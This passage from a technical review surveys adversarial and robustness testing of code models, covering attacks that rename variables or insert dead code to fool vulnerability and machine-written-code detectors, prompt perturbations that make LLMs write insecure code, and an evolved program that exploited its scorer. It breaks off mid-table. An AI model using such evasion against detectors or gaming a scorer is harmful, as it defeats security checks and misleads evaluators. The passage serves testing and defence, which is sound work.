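The disagreement about cost remains unexplained, and different data does not appear to be the reason. Duan and colleagues say they used the Juliet suite, while Tian and colleagues used data from two real C projects. But the training, validation and test sets are exactly the same sizes in both papers, and CodeBERT's accuracy is 63.76 per cent in both. Either the dataset's name or its description therefore appears to be wrong.

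Duan and colleagues' own attack, Strike, uses a language model to write the structural edits. For each block of code, it generates ten rewrites, for example by adding lines that do nothing or substituting an equivalent loop. Strike filters these, tests the most similar ones on the target, and then renames identifiers greedily. On CodeGPT, it fooled the vulnerability detector in 98.82 per cent of cases, against 94.95 for CODA and 62.46 for ALERT. Its query count covers only the tested model, so running time, which includes the language model's work, is also useful for comparison. Strike was the fastest of three methods on code summarisation but slower than CODA on clone detection.

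### RNNS: following a direction through real names

ALERT tries a fixed list of names for each variable. A larger list makes success more likely but requires more queries. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes RNNS, a method that uses earlier results to decide which part of a very large list to try next.

RNNS collects variable names from public code and uses a separate network to turn each into a vector, E(name). When a new name lowers the probability of the correct label, the method continues in the same direction. If the best name has just changed from a to b, it updates a running average of past steps,

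Δ′ = 0.8 Δ + 0.2 [E(b) − E(a)],

and searches around the point E(b) + Δ′. Suppose that a is at (0, 0), b is at (0.3, −0.2) and Δ is still zero. Then Δ′ is (0.06, −0.04), and the new search point is (0.36, −0.24). No name needs to lie exactly there, because RNNS takes the 60 nearest real names and tests each on the model. It does this up to six times per variable. The method resembles following a gradient, but it estimates the direction from the model's outputs and needs no weights.

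Two limits keep the new names close to the old ones. The cosine similarity must be above 0.85, and the lengths must differ by fewer than four characters. The comparison with ALERT covered 18 combinations of model and task. The table shows six of them, with ALERT's figure first and RNNS's second:

| Model and task | Success rate (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 52.29 / 69.18 | 1,080 / 588 |
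| CodeBERT, clones | 28.67 / 46.50 | 2,155 / 666 |
| CodeBERT, authorship | 34.98 / 73.39 | 683 / 1,030 |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 74.29 / 81.63 | 622 / 405 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 10.40 / 41.28 | 1,467 / 1,122 |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 58.82 / 80.39 | 1,227 / 697 |

RNNS had a higher success rate than ALERT in all 18 cases and used fewer queries in 13. Its successful examples renamed about 3.6 variables on average, compared with about six for ALERT. Both attacks only rename variables, but they choose from different sets of names. Without its two limits, RNNS's success rate on the CodeBERT authorship files rose from 73.39 to 91.74 per cent, and it used fewer than half as many queries. The list of permitted names may therefore explain part of RNNS's lead over ALERT, as it may for MOAA.

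One of Zhang, Ma and colleagues' experiments avoids this difficulty. They ran a particle swarm, a population search designed for English text, on CodeBERT with the same set of names as RNNS:

| Task | Success, swarm | Success, RNNS | Queries, swarm | Queries, RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 63.63% | 69.18% | 3,945 | 588 |
| Authorship | 52.29% | 73.39% | 4,350 | 1,030 |
| Programming problem solved | 47.30% | 75.12% | 5,076 | 816 |

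The swarm used four to seven times as many queries and still succeeded less often, which is the clearest evidence here against using population-based search on a large set of names. Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute the result to the number of possible names, which is much larger than the number of synonyms for an English word. However, the swarm is not a genetic algorithm, and nobody had adapted it to code for this experiment.

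An evolutionary search could also borrow from RNNS by having mutation replace a name with one of its neighbours in the vector space. Small changes to the genotype would then more often have small effects, and selection could build on them. Comparing this version with ordinary mutation would show whether the swarm failed because it kept a population or because it searched the names inefficiently.

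### Bayesian optimisation and attention

A genetic algorithm discards unsuccessful individuals along with their scores. Bayesian optimisation keeps every result and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested variants and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose the statistical model predicts that variant A will lower the probability of the correct label by 0.12, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and variant B by 0.10, with an uncertainty of 0.08. One common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 0.14 for A and 0.18 for B, so the search tests B next and then refits the statistical model with the new result.

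*Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (Huang, Sun and Yan, 2025) describes ITGen, a method that represents each variant of a program as a list of bits and uses failed attacks to predict which variants are most promising. In experiments on nine models, its success rate was on average 47.98 per cent higher than ALERT's and 69.70 per cent higher than that of BeamAttack, another renaming attack. These appear to be relative gains, so an improvement of 48 per cent would raise a success rate of 20 per cent to about 30 per cent.

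When Duan and colleagues reran the methods on clone detection with CodeGPT, ITGen succeeded in 15.47 per cent of cases, ALERT in 12.49, BeamAttack in 9.62 and CODA in 18.24. ITGen's relative gain over ALERT was about 24 per cent, half the average that Huang and colleagues report, though one pair of model and task can easily differ from an average over nine. ITGen and CODA were the fastest methods on this task and used the fewest queries. ITGen and ALERT are more directly comparable than ALERT and CODA because both rename identifiers.

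Fitting the statistical model takes computing time but no queries. The approach is therefore most useful when each query is expensive, as with a coding agent that costs dollars per run. It is less useful for a small classifier that can process thousands of variants in a few minutes.

*AACEGEN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces AaceGEN, a method that uses the model's attention to decide what to change, treating the parts of the program with the largest attention weights as the most promising. AaceGEN chooses from a library of behaviour-preserving changes and limits how many it may apply to one program. Li and colleagues report that it did better than three baselines in nine combinations of task and model. Because it uses attention weights, it seems to need access to either the tested model's internals or a similar model that supplies the weights.

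A token with a large attention weight can still have little effect, because its contribution is its weight multiplied by its row of the matrix V. A token with a weight of 0.7 and a row of (0, 0) contributes nothing, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a row of (5, 0) contributes (0.5, 0). A gradient takes both factors into account. ALERT's importance scores measure the effect on the model's output directly, which requires extra queries.

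### Choosing a search method

A tester can also combine the methods, using random changes first to find the easy failures, then a greedy search on the remaining programs, and then searches that take more computation on whatever is left. The table describes a basic version of each method. "Score" means a graded output, such as the probability of the correct label.

| Search | Access needed | Cost per candidate | Strength | Typical failure |
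|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Label | One query | Finds common failures quickly and gives a baseline | Misses rare combinations |
| Greedy | Score | One query | Uses few queries when one or two changes are enough | Keeps an early choice that rules out a better combination |
| Evolutionary | Score | One query | Combines many kinds of edit, including structural ones | Uses many queries, or fills the population with near-copies |
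| Bayesian | Score | One query, plus fitting a statistical model | Learns from failed attempts, so it suits expensive models | Predicts poorly when there are many possible edits or their effects interact |
| Gradient-based | Weights | One gradient ranks the whole vocabulary, then one query per candidate checked | Screens thousands of tokens cheaply | Misjudges large steps and names of several tokens, and can't directly rank edits such as swapping statements |

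## Testing models that generate code

A code-generating model may write a different program each time it gets the same task description, because it samples each token from a probability distribution. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. A search therefore has no single probability of a correct label to lower, so the tester has to generate several programs, run them and combine the results into a score. Asgari and colleagues list code generation among the tasks that metamorphic testing still has to expand to.

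The search can evolve the task description or the code around the place where the new program should go. Two descriptions are equivalent if they specify the same behaviour, but no parser or compiler can check this.

Each candidate also takes more computation to evaluate. With ten programs per description, a search as large as ALERT's 1,280 queries for a function with four variables would have to generate 12,800 programs. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) reports that, for Java tasks, it took about 18 seconds to get a program from the model, 320 seconds to generate test data for it and 16 seconds to run the tests.

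### Four ways to score the answers

The most direct fitness measure is the fall in the pass rate. If nine out of ten programs pass all the unit tests with the original description and six out of ten pass after a rewording, the fitness is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Unit tests run a program on fixed inputs, so this measure misses any fault that those inputs do not trigger. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses language models to write wrong programs that pass a benchmark's basic tests but fail a larger, hidden set. Ordinary tests also do not check security. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026), 88 per cent of the Python programs that Qwen3-Coder wrote from the original prompts worked, but only 56 per cent both worked and were secure. The pass rate also does not register small steps towards failure when the model is strong.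 If all ten programs pass under every wording, every rewording has a fitness of zero, so selection cannot favour one over another.

A tester who can read token probabilities can instead measure how likely the model is to write a reference answer, a program known to be correct. This score is smooth, deterministic and needs only one run of the model. But most tasks have many correct solutions, so the score can fall even when the model becomes more likely to write a correct program. Suppose a model writes the reference, a loop, with a probability of 0.30 and an equally correct one-line version with a probability of 0.60. Rewording the task changes these to 0.10 and 0.85. The probability of the reference falls by two thirds, while the probability of a correct program rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

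Text similarity metrics such as BLEU compare the generated program with a reference or with the program generated from the original description. Similarity is quick to compute, but it can stay high when a program breaks, for example when `<` becomes `<=`, and it drops when every variable is renamed, even though the program still works. A search that rewards low similarity will therefore tend to find programs with new names and layouts rather than broken ones.

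The last option is to run the programs written for two equivalent descriptions on the same inputs and count how often their outputs differ. This doesn't require a known correct answer, but it misses errors that both programs share and raises false alarms where the description leaves something open, such as what to return for an empty list. Programs written for the same description can also disagree. Suppose only two behaviours are possible, and the model produces the first with probability p for one description and q for the other. Two programs for different descriptions then disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). With p = q = 0.8 that is 0.32, although the wording made no difference. Subtracting the average disagreement within each description leaves (p − q)², which is 0 when p = q. Even a large effect, such as p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, gives only 0.09.

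### How a search selects luck

The pass rate is an estimate from a few samples, and choosing the lowest of many estimates distorts it. Take 50 equivalent prompts, each of which truly leads to a correct program 80 per cent of the time, and score each on ten programs. The chance that a given prompt scores 50 per cent or less is

Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(10, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.033,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of ten. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

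1 − (1 − 0.033)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.81.

The lowest of the 50 scores averages about 49 per cent. A tester who reported it would claim that one wording lowers the pass rate by 31 points, when no wording has any effect.

Further generations make this worse. After ten generations of 50 prompts, there is a 96 per cent chance that some prompt has scored 40 per cent or less. An algorithm that keeps its best individuals also keeps their lucky scores, so a graph of the best result so far will show steady progress. The children of a lucky prompt inherit its wording, but this does not make them more likely to get a lucky score.

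The remedy is to discard the winning prompt's score and generate fresh programs for it. In the example, the new score will average 80 per cent again. Suppose instead that one of the 50 prompts really lowers the pass rate to 50 per cent. It has a 62 per cent chance of scoring five or less out of ten, while the other 49 will produce an average of 1.6 such scores between them, so a low score is more often luck than a real effect. The tester can then generate 40 fresh programs for each low-scoring prompt and keep the prompts with at most 26 passes. This keeps a truly bad prompt about 98 per cent of the time and an ordinary one about 2 per cent. The procedure takes around 590 programs. Scoring all 50 prompts on 40 programs each from the start would take 2,000, but would be less likely to miss the bad prompt.

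The original prompt also needs fresh samples, especially if the tester chose the task because the model had just solved it. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of passing each task and the tester samples one program before rewording the prompt and one after, 16 per cent of tasks would go from pass to fail even if the rewording had no effect, and 16 per cent would go from fail to pass. Counting only the first group makes any rewording look harmful. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) counts both. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost about 9.7 per cent under one kind of prompt mutation. Prompts that gave the same information in several places, such as a description, constraints and examples, tended to be robust.

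Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, removes most of the variation between answers to the same prompt. Sternfeld and colleagues generated three programs for each of 324 combinations of model and task at this setting, and the test results varied in only two combinations. But testing only at temperature zero can make a model look more fragile than it is. If a model gives a safe line of code a probability of 0.51 and an unsafe one 0.49, a tiny change in the prompt may reverse the order and make every answer at temperature zero unsafe. At a temperature of one, the share of unsafe answers would barely change. Testers who find a failure at temperature zero therefore also need to sample repeatedly at the temperature developers use.

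### The smallest change that causes a failure

Paul, Zhu and Bayley ask how far a description must move before the model fails. For a task description t, a model M and a distance d between descriptions, the minimal distance to failure is

Δ(t, M) = min { d(x, t) : M fails on x },

where x ranges over the permitted rewordings. They also define a maximal safe distance, the distance to the farthest description on which the model succeeds without failing on anything closer. If the model succeeds at distances 0.1 and 0.2 and fails at 0.35, with no permitted description in between, the safe distance is 0.2 and the distance to failure is 0.35. Averaging both over many tasks gives the model's robustness.

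They tested Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama2-13B, Falcon and Codex (through GitHub Copilot) on 900 Java tasks. All four models are old by 2026 standards. The search replaced words with near neighbours in a table of word vectors, sorted the resulting paraphrases by distance, and tried them in that order until one failed. It was not evolutionary, because it had no population and did not use earlier results to choose what to try next. An evolutionary tool, EvoSuite, generated the unit tests. Each task took about 14 or 15 queries on average, and the models were less robust on more complex tasks.

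Paul and colleagues conclude that replacing two or three words is typically enough to make a model write an incorrect program. That figure depends on how they measured the distance between a paraphrase and the original description. When they sorted paraphrases by the number of changed words, the first failure had only 1.1 to 1.4 changed words on average. Even that may overstate the minimum, because the experiment generated only 236 paraphrases per task on average and could have missed closer failures. A 17-word description has about 21 million versions if up to five words are replaced, each by one of its five nearest neighbours.

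Many paraphrases also change the task. In the published examples, the second-nearest neighbour of "write" is "read", and "character" can become "protagonist". Paul and colleagues allow such slips because human users make them, but a model that responds differently to a different request has not necessarily failed. Their formal definition counts any difference between the programs written for the original and the paraphrase as a failure, so it would include a paraphrase that led the model to correct an earlier mistake.

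Chance could explain part of the result. If a model wrote a program with different behaviour one time in 14, whatever the wording, it would also take 14 queries on average to reach the first failure. Paul and colleagues used ten measures of distance, and the average number of queries was between 13 and 17 for all of them. This would be expected if the order of the paraphrases hardly mattered, although the measures may also produce similar orders. Running the unchanged description 14 times would provide the missing baseline.

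### Language models as mutation operators

Replacing words from a table produces clumsy sentences, so newer searches ask a language model to reword one description or combine two. *CoCoEvo* (2025) does this with code, evolving programs to find correct ones. It sends the model two faulty programs for crossover, and for mutation it asks the model to achieve the same result by a different approach. In its published example of mutation, however, the model repairs the program by adding diagonal neighbours that the first version had ignored. This helps in a search for a correct program, but it would spoil a robustness test, where the altered code must behave exactly like the original.

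In *SPARK* (2026), GPT-4o preserved the meaning of a task description in 96.4 per cent of single rewordings, but errors accumulate over many generations. If each rewording independently preserves the meaning with a probability of 0.964, about 69 per cent of descriptions will keep their original meaning after ten rewordings.

Selecting the rewordings that make the model fail then increases the proportion of errors. Among 1,000 single rewordings, about 36 would change the meaning. Suppose that all 36 make the model fail the original tests, and that 5 per cent of the 964 faithful ones, about 48, also do. Then 43 per cent of the failures would be false, although fewer than 4 per cent of the rewordings changed the meaning. A tester should therefore compare every selected rewording with the original description instead of relying on the average quality of the mutations.

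Language models also introduce biases that random word swaps do not. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that repeated prompting tends to make evolved code more complex, and that different models write in different styles. It suggests using several models in one search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports that programs converge when a language model mutates them repeatedly. Its main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, made chains of 300 changes from three starting programs, under 50 wordings of the instruction. The experiment accepted every valid change, so selection could not have caused the convergence. A tester can use the same set-up as a control. If prompts become harder over 20 generations even when the search accepts every valid rewording, the cause is the mutating model's biases rather than selection for fitness.

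### Random and evolved prompts on recent models

Small random edits to a prompt can change the code a model writes, even without evolutionary search. Sternfeld and colleagues tested CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B on tasks with separate tests for function and security. They mutated every token in a prompt in 18 ways: six changed one character, six changed three characters and six replaced the token with a similar one. This produced roughly 1,800 to 2,600 altered prompts per task. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made DeepSeek-Coder leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its target folder. Mutations did more harm than good overall, and those in the middle of the prompt were the most harmful. At most positions where any mutation had an effect, only a few of the 18 did.

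A guided search might suit failures this scattered, but a pass or fail at temperature zero gives it little guidance. In another experiment, Sternfeld and colleagues trained small classifiers, or probes, to predict from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt whether the program would be secure. The probes' scores for ranking secure cases above insecure ones averaged 0.753 for flaws such as missing input checks and 0.674 for flaws such as a weak default setting, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A search could instead use a probe's graded output as its fitness before the model wrote any code. This would require white-box access, and probes with scores this low would often mislead the search.

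*Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (2025) applied a fixed list of ten kinds of mutation to benchmark prompts and ran five code models on 12,834 variants. It found that slight changes to the prompts could affect performance significantly. *XOXO* (2025) used a greedy search to find behaviour-preserving changes to the surrounding code that led coding assistants to write faulty or vulnerable programs.

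In *From Failing to Passing* (2026), Akli, Akli and colleagues use a genetic search to make models succeed rather than fail. Their method, RuleEvol, evolves sets of rules for rewriting task descriptions. One rule turns mathematical symbols such as ≤ into words without changing the limits. A language model mutates a rule set after seeing which tasks the set helped and which it harmed, or merges two sets. A third operator deletes one rule. The fitness is the number of tasks whose programs pass.

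The search guards against luck by testing each child on fresh tasks and choosing the final rules on another 100 tasks not used during the evolution. The first check is weak because a child needs to solve only one more task than its parent. With 20 tasks and an even chance of success on each, a child no better than its parent would pass about 44 per cent of the time, so the separate final choice is important.

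On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, the evolved rules alone repaired up to 21.6 per cent of failures, compared with up to 7.9 per cent for adding the failure message to the prompt. A second attempt with the unchanged description would be another useful baseline, since a model that solves a task half the time would repair half of its failures on that task by trying again. A tester could turn RuleEvol into a robustness test by rewarding rules that make passing programs fail. Because each rule applies to many tasks, the result would describe a type of weakness rather than a failure on one prompt.

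*BenchEvolver* (2026) comes closest to an evolutionary test of recent leading models, but it changes the task. A language model mutates the reference solution so that the old algorithm no longer suffices, then writes a new description and new tests for it. The system checks that these agree, gives each target model several attempts, and keeps the task only if the models do worse than on the original. It produced 55 new problems from 43 hard ones. GPT-5.5 solved 97.1 per cent of the originals and 62.3 per cent of the new problems, and the average for eight models fell from 87.0 to 45.7 per cent, with four attempts each.

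The search chose its hard problems using GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so GPT-5.5's drop in score cannot be explained by selecting problems on which it happened to score badly. It is less certain whether the evolution itself helped. In a smaller experiment with 65 starting problems, the full system produced an acceptable harder version of 45, and the system without memory of earlier attempts did so for 37, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that fails a harder problem may still be consistent across equivalent descriptions of the original.

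Nobody seems to have published an evolutionary robustness test of a current leading code-writing model. Such a test would evolve equivalent prompts or surrounding code and retest the most successful variants. The field moves fast, so one could exist without being widely known.

### Comparing searches at equal token cost

Two papers from 2026 examine the more common use of evolutionary search with language models, which is finding good programs rather than testing a model's robustness. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies on five optimisation tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 steps each. The ranking of the strategies depended on the budget. On a task about planning data transfers, one strategy came last when judged on a single run and first when judged on the best of 40. The best split of the budget between more runs and longer runs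 also varied by strategy and task.

A second paper by the same group, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), compares these searches with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone. An evolutionary step used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because its prompt contains the current program and part of the search's history, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Sampling therefore gets nearly six times as many attempts for the same number of tokens. With equal token budgets, evolution outperformed sampling by 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and strategy, and by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, which were all on one geometry problem. These margins are lower limits, because evolution was still improving at the largest budget compared, while sampling had nearly stopped. The main runs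 used gpt-5-mini.

Comparing evolution and sampling at equal token counts made less difference than one would expect from the paper's argument. With equal numbers of programs, evolution was within 5 per cent of sampling in 11 of the 15 combinations, and its average lead fell only from 9 to 7 per cent when tokens were equal. The largest correction came from excluding winning programs that exploited the scorer, which reduced the lead to 2 per cent. One such program scored five times the baseline on a scheduling task by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions, which the scorer accepted. A rewording that drops a requirement from a task description would exploit a robustness test in the same way.

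The sixfold difference in cost would probably not carry over to testing, where most of the tokens go to the model being tested. Suppose each generated program takes 2,000 tokens and every rewording needs ten programs. If an evolutionary mutation takes 5,000 tokens and an independent rewording takes 500, the totals are 25,000 and 20,500, so the evolutionary method uses about 22 per cent more. Evolutionary search should still be compared with independent rewordings of the original description, using the same total number of tokens and the same retesting of winners. Independent rewordings also don't accumulate errors in meaning, because each is made directly from the original.

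## Checking a failure, finding its cause and repairing the model

A search ends with altered programs that change the model's answer. Some of them may expose a fault in the model, but a mistake in an edit can also change the answer, so the tester has to check the programs first.

### Checking that the program still works

Parsing finds missing brackets and other broken syntax. Compiling also finds undefined names, mismatched types and variables declared twice. An edit can get past both checks and still change what a program does. Take this Java class:

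```java
class Counter {
    int total = 0;

    void add(int n) {
        int step = 2 * n;
        total = total + step;
    }
}
```

Renaming `step` to `total` turns the last line of the method into `total = total + total`. All three names now refer to the local variable, a problem programmers call variable capture. The code still compiles, but the method no longer updates the counter.

A renaming tool can prevent this case by rejecting any name that already occurs in the method, but some collisions are harder to see. A C macro is a shorthand that the compiler expands before it translates the program:

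```c
#define SWAP(a, b) { int tmp = a; a = b; b = tmp; }
```

The macro `SWAP(x, y)` declares its own variable `tmp`, a name that does not appear in the function that calls it. If the search renames `x` to `tmp`, the macro assigns to its own `tmp` instead of the function's, and the two values are not swapped. Renaming can also break code outside the function. For example, the Python call `resize(width=200)` fails if the parameter `width` is renamed.

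If a change only renames things, the tester can check it without test inputs. The tester expands the macros, replaces each name in both versions with the number of its declaration, and compares the results. If they match, every name still refers to the same thing, and the programs can behave differently only if they look up their own variables by name while running.

Other edits need different checks. Asgari and colleagues point to a link with mutation testing, an older technique that makes small changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them. Some of these changes do not affect the program's behaviour, and testers have developed ways to recognise such "equivalent mutants". One is to compile both versions with optimisation switched on and compare the machine code. If the machine code is identical, the versions behave the same, but versions that behave the same can also compile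 to different machine code.

The tester can also run both versions on the same inputs. MIST, the evolutionary method in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, sometimes replaces `x += y` with `x = x + y`, which its developers treat as equivalent. In Python, that depends on the type of `x`:

```python
def with_item(items, item):
    items += [item]
    return items
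```

`with_item([1], 2)` returns `[1, 2]` before and after the edit, so a test of the returned value passes. But the original also adds the item to the caller's list, while the edited function builds a new list and leaves the caller's unchanged. A thorough comparison therefore also covers changes to the arguments, printed output and exceptions. Changing `a + b` to `b + a`, another edit in Asgari and colleagues' catalogue, doesn't affect the result for integers but joins two strings in the wrong order.

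Even a thorough comparison covers only the inputs that the tester tries. If two versions of a function differ for just one 32-bit integer, a million random inputs will miss it 99.98 per cent of the time. When n random inputs show no difference, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the versions differ on fewer than about 3/n of inputs drawn the same way. For 1,000 inputs, that limit is 0.3 per cent, and an attacker might choose the inputs on which the versions differ.

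Many functions in the standard datasets can't run on their own, because they use types and functions defined elsewhere in a large project. Panichella (2025), in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, renamed functions and parameters in such code, checked the syntax with a parser, and inspected a sample by hand. A tester who has time to inspect only a sample should take it from the failures, because a search that rewards changed answers also tends to select faulty edits.

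### Deciding whether the label still holds

A change to a program can leave its behavior the same and still call for a different label. Asgari and colleagues describe two kinds of test that require opposite answers. In the usual dead-code test, the tester inserts code that never runs, and the model should give the same answer as before. In a security test they propose, the tester inserts an insecure pattern that has no effect and checks whether the model flags it. For example, a buffer overflow inside `if (1 == 2)` could be used in either test.

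Suppose a tester inserts code blocks that never run into 200 safe functions. The blocks contain a buffer overflow in 145 functions and are harmless in the other 55. The classifier flags 45 functions from the first group and 15 from the second. If the label depends on whether the flaw can run, all 60 flags are errors. If it depends on whether flawed code is present, the classifier makes 115 errors, because it wrongly flags 15 functions and misses the overflow in 100. The tester should choose the labelling rule before the search starts, or insert only harmless blocks.

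Detectors of machine-written code raise a different problem, because their labels depend on who wrote the code. MIST renames identifiers in human-written functions using names proposed by CodeT5, but the functions keep the label "human-written". Its successful attacks changed an average of only 6 to 18 per cent of the identifiers, so most of these labels are reasonable. A function with mostly machine-chosen names would be much harder to label.

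### Undoing the edits

Suppose a search misled a classifier about a vulnerable function with three edits. It renamed a variable (A), added an unused variable (B) and turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop (C). Three edits give only eight versions, so the tester can run them all:

| Edits present | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| A | 0.46 |
| B | 0.89 |
| C | 0.44 |
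| A and B | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.21 |
| B and C | 0.43 |
| A, B and C | 0.20 |

The table shows that edits A and C are each enough alone to mislead the classifier. Undoing any single edit leaves two in place, and all three pairs still mislead it, so a tester who tried only that might conclude that no edit mattered.

Twenty edits have over a million combinations, too many to try. The tester can instead undo one edit, leave it undone if the model still fails, and continue until undoing any remaining edit would restore the correct answer. This takes at most 210 queries for 20 edits. In this example, undoing A first leaves only C, and undoing C first leaves only A, so repeating the process in another order can reveal a second cause. Each intermediate version also needs the validity checks, because one edit may rename a variable that another edit added.

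The tester then needs to find out which property of the remaining edit misled the model. A new name might mislead it through its meaning or because it splits into more tokens. An inserted block might do so through its content or by pushing the vulnerable line past the model's 512-token limit. The tester can distinguish these explanations with a control edit. For a name, the control is an unrelated name with the same number of tokens. For a block, it can be a comment of the same length in the same place, provided that the model's input includes comments.

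An edit selected for one function may work only on that function. The tester should apply it to functions not used in the search, and count how many of the model's predictions change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right.

Testing the edit on other models narrows down the cause further. If CodeBERT and CodeT5 both fail after fine-tuning on the same functions, the training data is a likely cause. If only CodeBERT fails, fine-tuning it again from a different random starting point would show whether the failure was specific to one training run.

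### What a count of surviving edits can hide

Counting which edits appear most often in the successful programs is not a substitute for this work. The table below gives hypothetical counts from a search that used four kinds of edit. "Offered" is the number of times the search tried an edit, and "surviving" is the number of times it appears in the final programs. The last column is the number of times that undoing one surviving edit, and no others, made the model's answer correct again.

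| Edit | Offered | Surviving | Survival rate | Correct again when undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 6,000 | 300 | 5% | 90 |
| Wrap code in `if (true)` | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 120 |
| Add an unused variable | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 12 |
| Add `+ 0` to a number | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 3 |

Renaming accounts for 300 of the 650 surviving edits, more than any other type. But the search tried renaming three times as often as any other edit, and only 5 per cent of those attempts survived. Edits involving unused variables have the highest survival rate.

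Selection keeps or discards whole programs, however, so a useless edit can survive if the same program contains an effective one. Undoing `if (true)` restored the correct answer in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for renaming and 10 per cent for unused variables. If 100 of the 120 unused variables appeared alongside `if (true)`, that would explain why removing them seldom helped.

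The failure may still be due to the size of the edit. Suppose the tester takes 200 fresh functions that the model labels correctly. Wrapping code in `if (true)` changes the model's answer for 30 of them, and adding a comment of the same length changes it for 24. Both edits mislead the model on 16 functions, the `if` alone on 14 and the comment alone on 8. If the two edits were equally harmful, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29 per cent of the time. The tester therefore has good evidence that an insertion of this length can mislead the model, but little evidence that the `if` matters.

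The same caution applies to the Code2Vec study, in which `if (true)` and a function that returns its input unchanged survived most often. Repeating the search with randomly chosen parents would show how often each edit survives without selection. The tester should also count each run as one observation, because programs from the same run share ancestors.

### What 45 studies have tested

Most researchers have used edits that are easy to make and check. Asgari and colleagues searched for studies published between 2019 and September 2024 and found 121 different edits in the 45 papers they selected. The table shows the main groups:

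| Kind of edit | Example | Different edits | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `count` to `var1` | 15 | 39 |
| Dead code | add an `if (false)` block | 27 | 29 |
| Control flow | `for` to `while` | 19 | 26 |
| Data | `8` to `2 * 4` | 16 | 20 |
| Functions | move code into a new function | 12 | 11 |
| Comments | delete a comment | 3 | 4 |
| Library calls | `printf` to `cout` | 3 | 3 |

Renaming and dead code also give an attacker the most freedom, because both can introduce features from programs with a different label. Changes to library calls and function structure are common in maintenance work but harder to make without affecting behaviour. The review therefore provides much more evidence on how sensitive models are to names than on how they respond when a developer reorganises a program.

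The review lists 16 studies that applied edits in a single pass, without using the model's outputs to choose the next edit, and five that used evolutionary search. Clone detection and method name prediction were the most common tasks, with 13 studies each. Six studies covered vulnerability detection and two covered program repair. Java appeared in 33 studies and JavaScript in five, although JavaScript is one of the languages developers most often use with GitHub Copilot.

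CodeBERT was tested most often, in 15 studies, followed by GraphCodeBERT in 12. Codex and Copilot appeared in one study each. Asgari and colleagues found no studies of newer models such as StarCoder2 or DeepSeek-Coder. Researchers have tested more recent models since the review's cut-off date.

The 45 studies are hard to compare because they use more than 60 names for their measures, sometimes several for the same measure. They rarely report confidence intervals or test for statistical significance. All of them measure robustness, but Asgari and colleagues suggest using similar tests for other qualities, such as whether a model's explanations stay the same after renaming, or whether a small change in the input makes the model reveal private training data.

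### Training on the failures

The usual repair is to fine-tune the model again with altered programs added to its training data. The ALERT paper tested this repair only on adversarial examples found beforehand. MIST provides a more detailed example of repair.

MIST (Multi-objective Identifier and Structure Transformation) evolves training examples for CodeGPTSensor, a classifier that predicts whether a person or a language model wrote a function. The data consists of 288,508 Python pairs and 222,335 Java pairs, each with one human-written function and one from a 2023 version of ChatGPT.

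The search uses NSGA-II with a population of 30. Half of its mutations rename an identifier, choosing from 40 names proposed by CodeT5, and half change the code's structure. Like CODA's, the structural changes imitate code from the opposite class, but MIST counts how often each structure occurs in the whole class instead of in a few similar programs. The search minimises the classifier's confidence in the correct label, the difference in meaning between old and new names, and the number of changed characters.

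In one published example, CodeGPTSensor classified a function as machine-written with 99.99 per cent confidence. After a `for` loop in the function was replaced with a `while` loop, the model classified it as human-written with 99.90 per cent confidence.

The study compared MIST with ALERT, CODA and MOAA on CodeGPTSensor and another detector, GPTSniffer. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Detector and language | ALERT | CODA | MOAA | MIST |
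|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSniffer, Java | 18.0 | 30.6 | 59.9 | 48.4 |
| CodeGPTSensor, Java | 20.6 | 29.4 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| GPTSniffer, Python | 6.6 | 7.6 | 52.0 | 74.1 |
| CodeGPTSensor, Python | 6.2 | 6.8 | 53.6 | 60.2 |

MIST did best in three of the four cases, but it can change structure as well as names, while ALERT and MOAA only rename. On Java, MIST needed far fewer queries than MOAA to reach its first success. On Python it needed more (62 against MOAA's 15 when attacking GPTSniffer).

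For the repair, the researchers ran MIST on a random tenth of the training functions. When an attack failed, they kept the version that came closest to succeeding. They then fine-tuned CodeGPTSensor for one pass over a mixture of 70 per cent original and 30 per cent altered code, and measured its accuracy:

| Test functions | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
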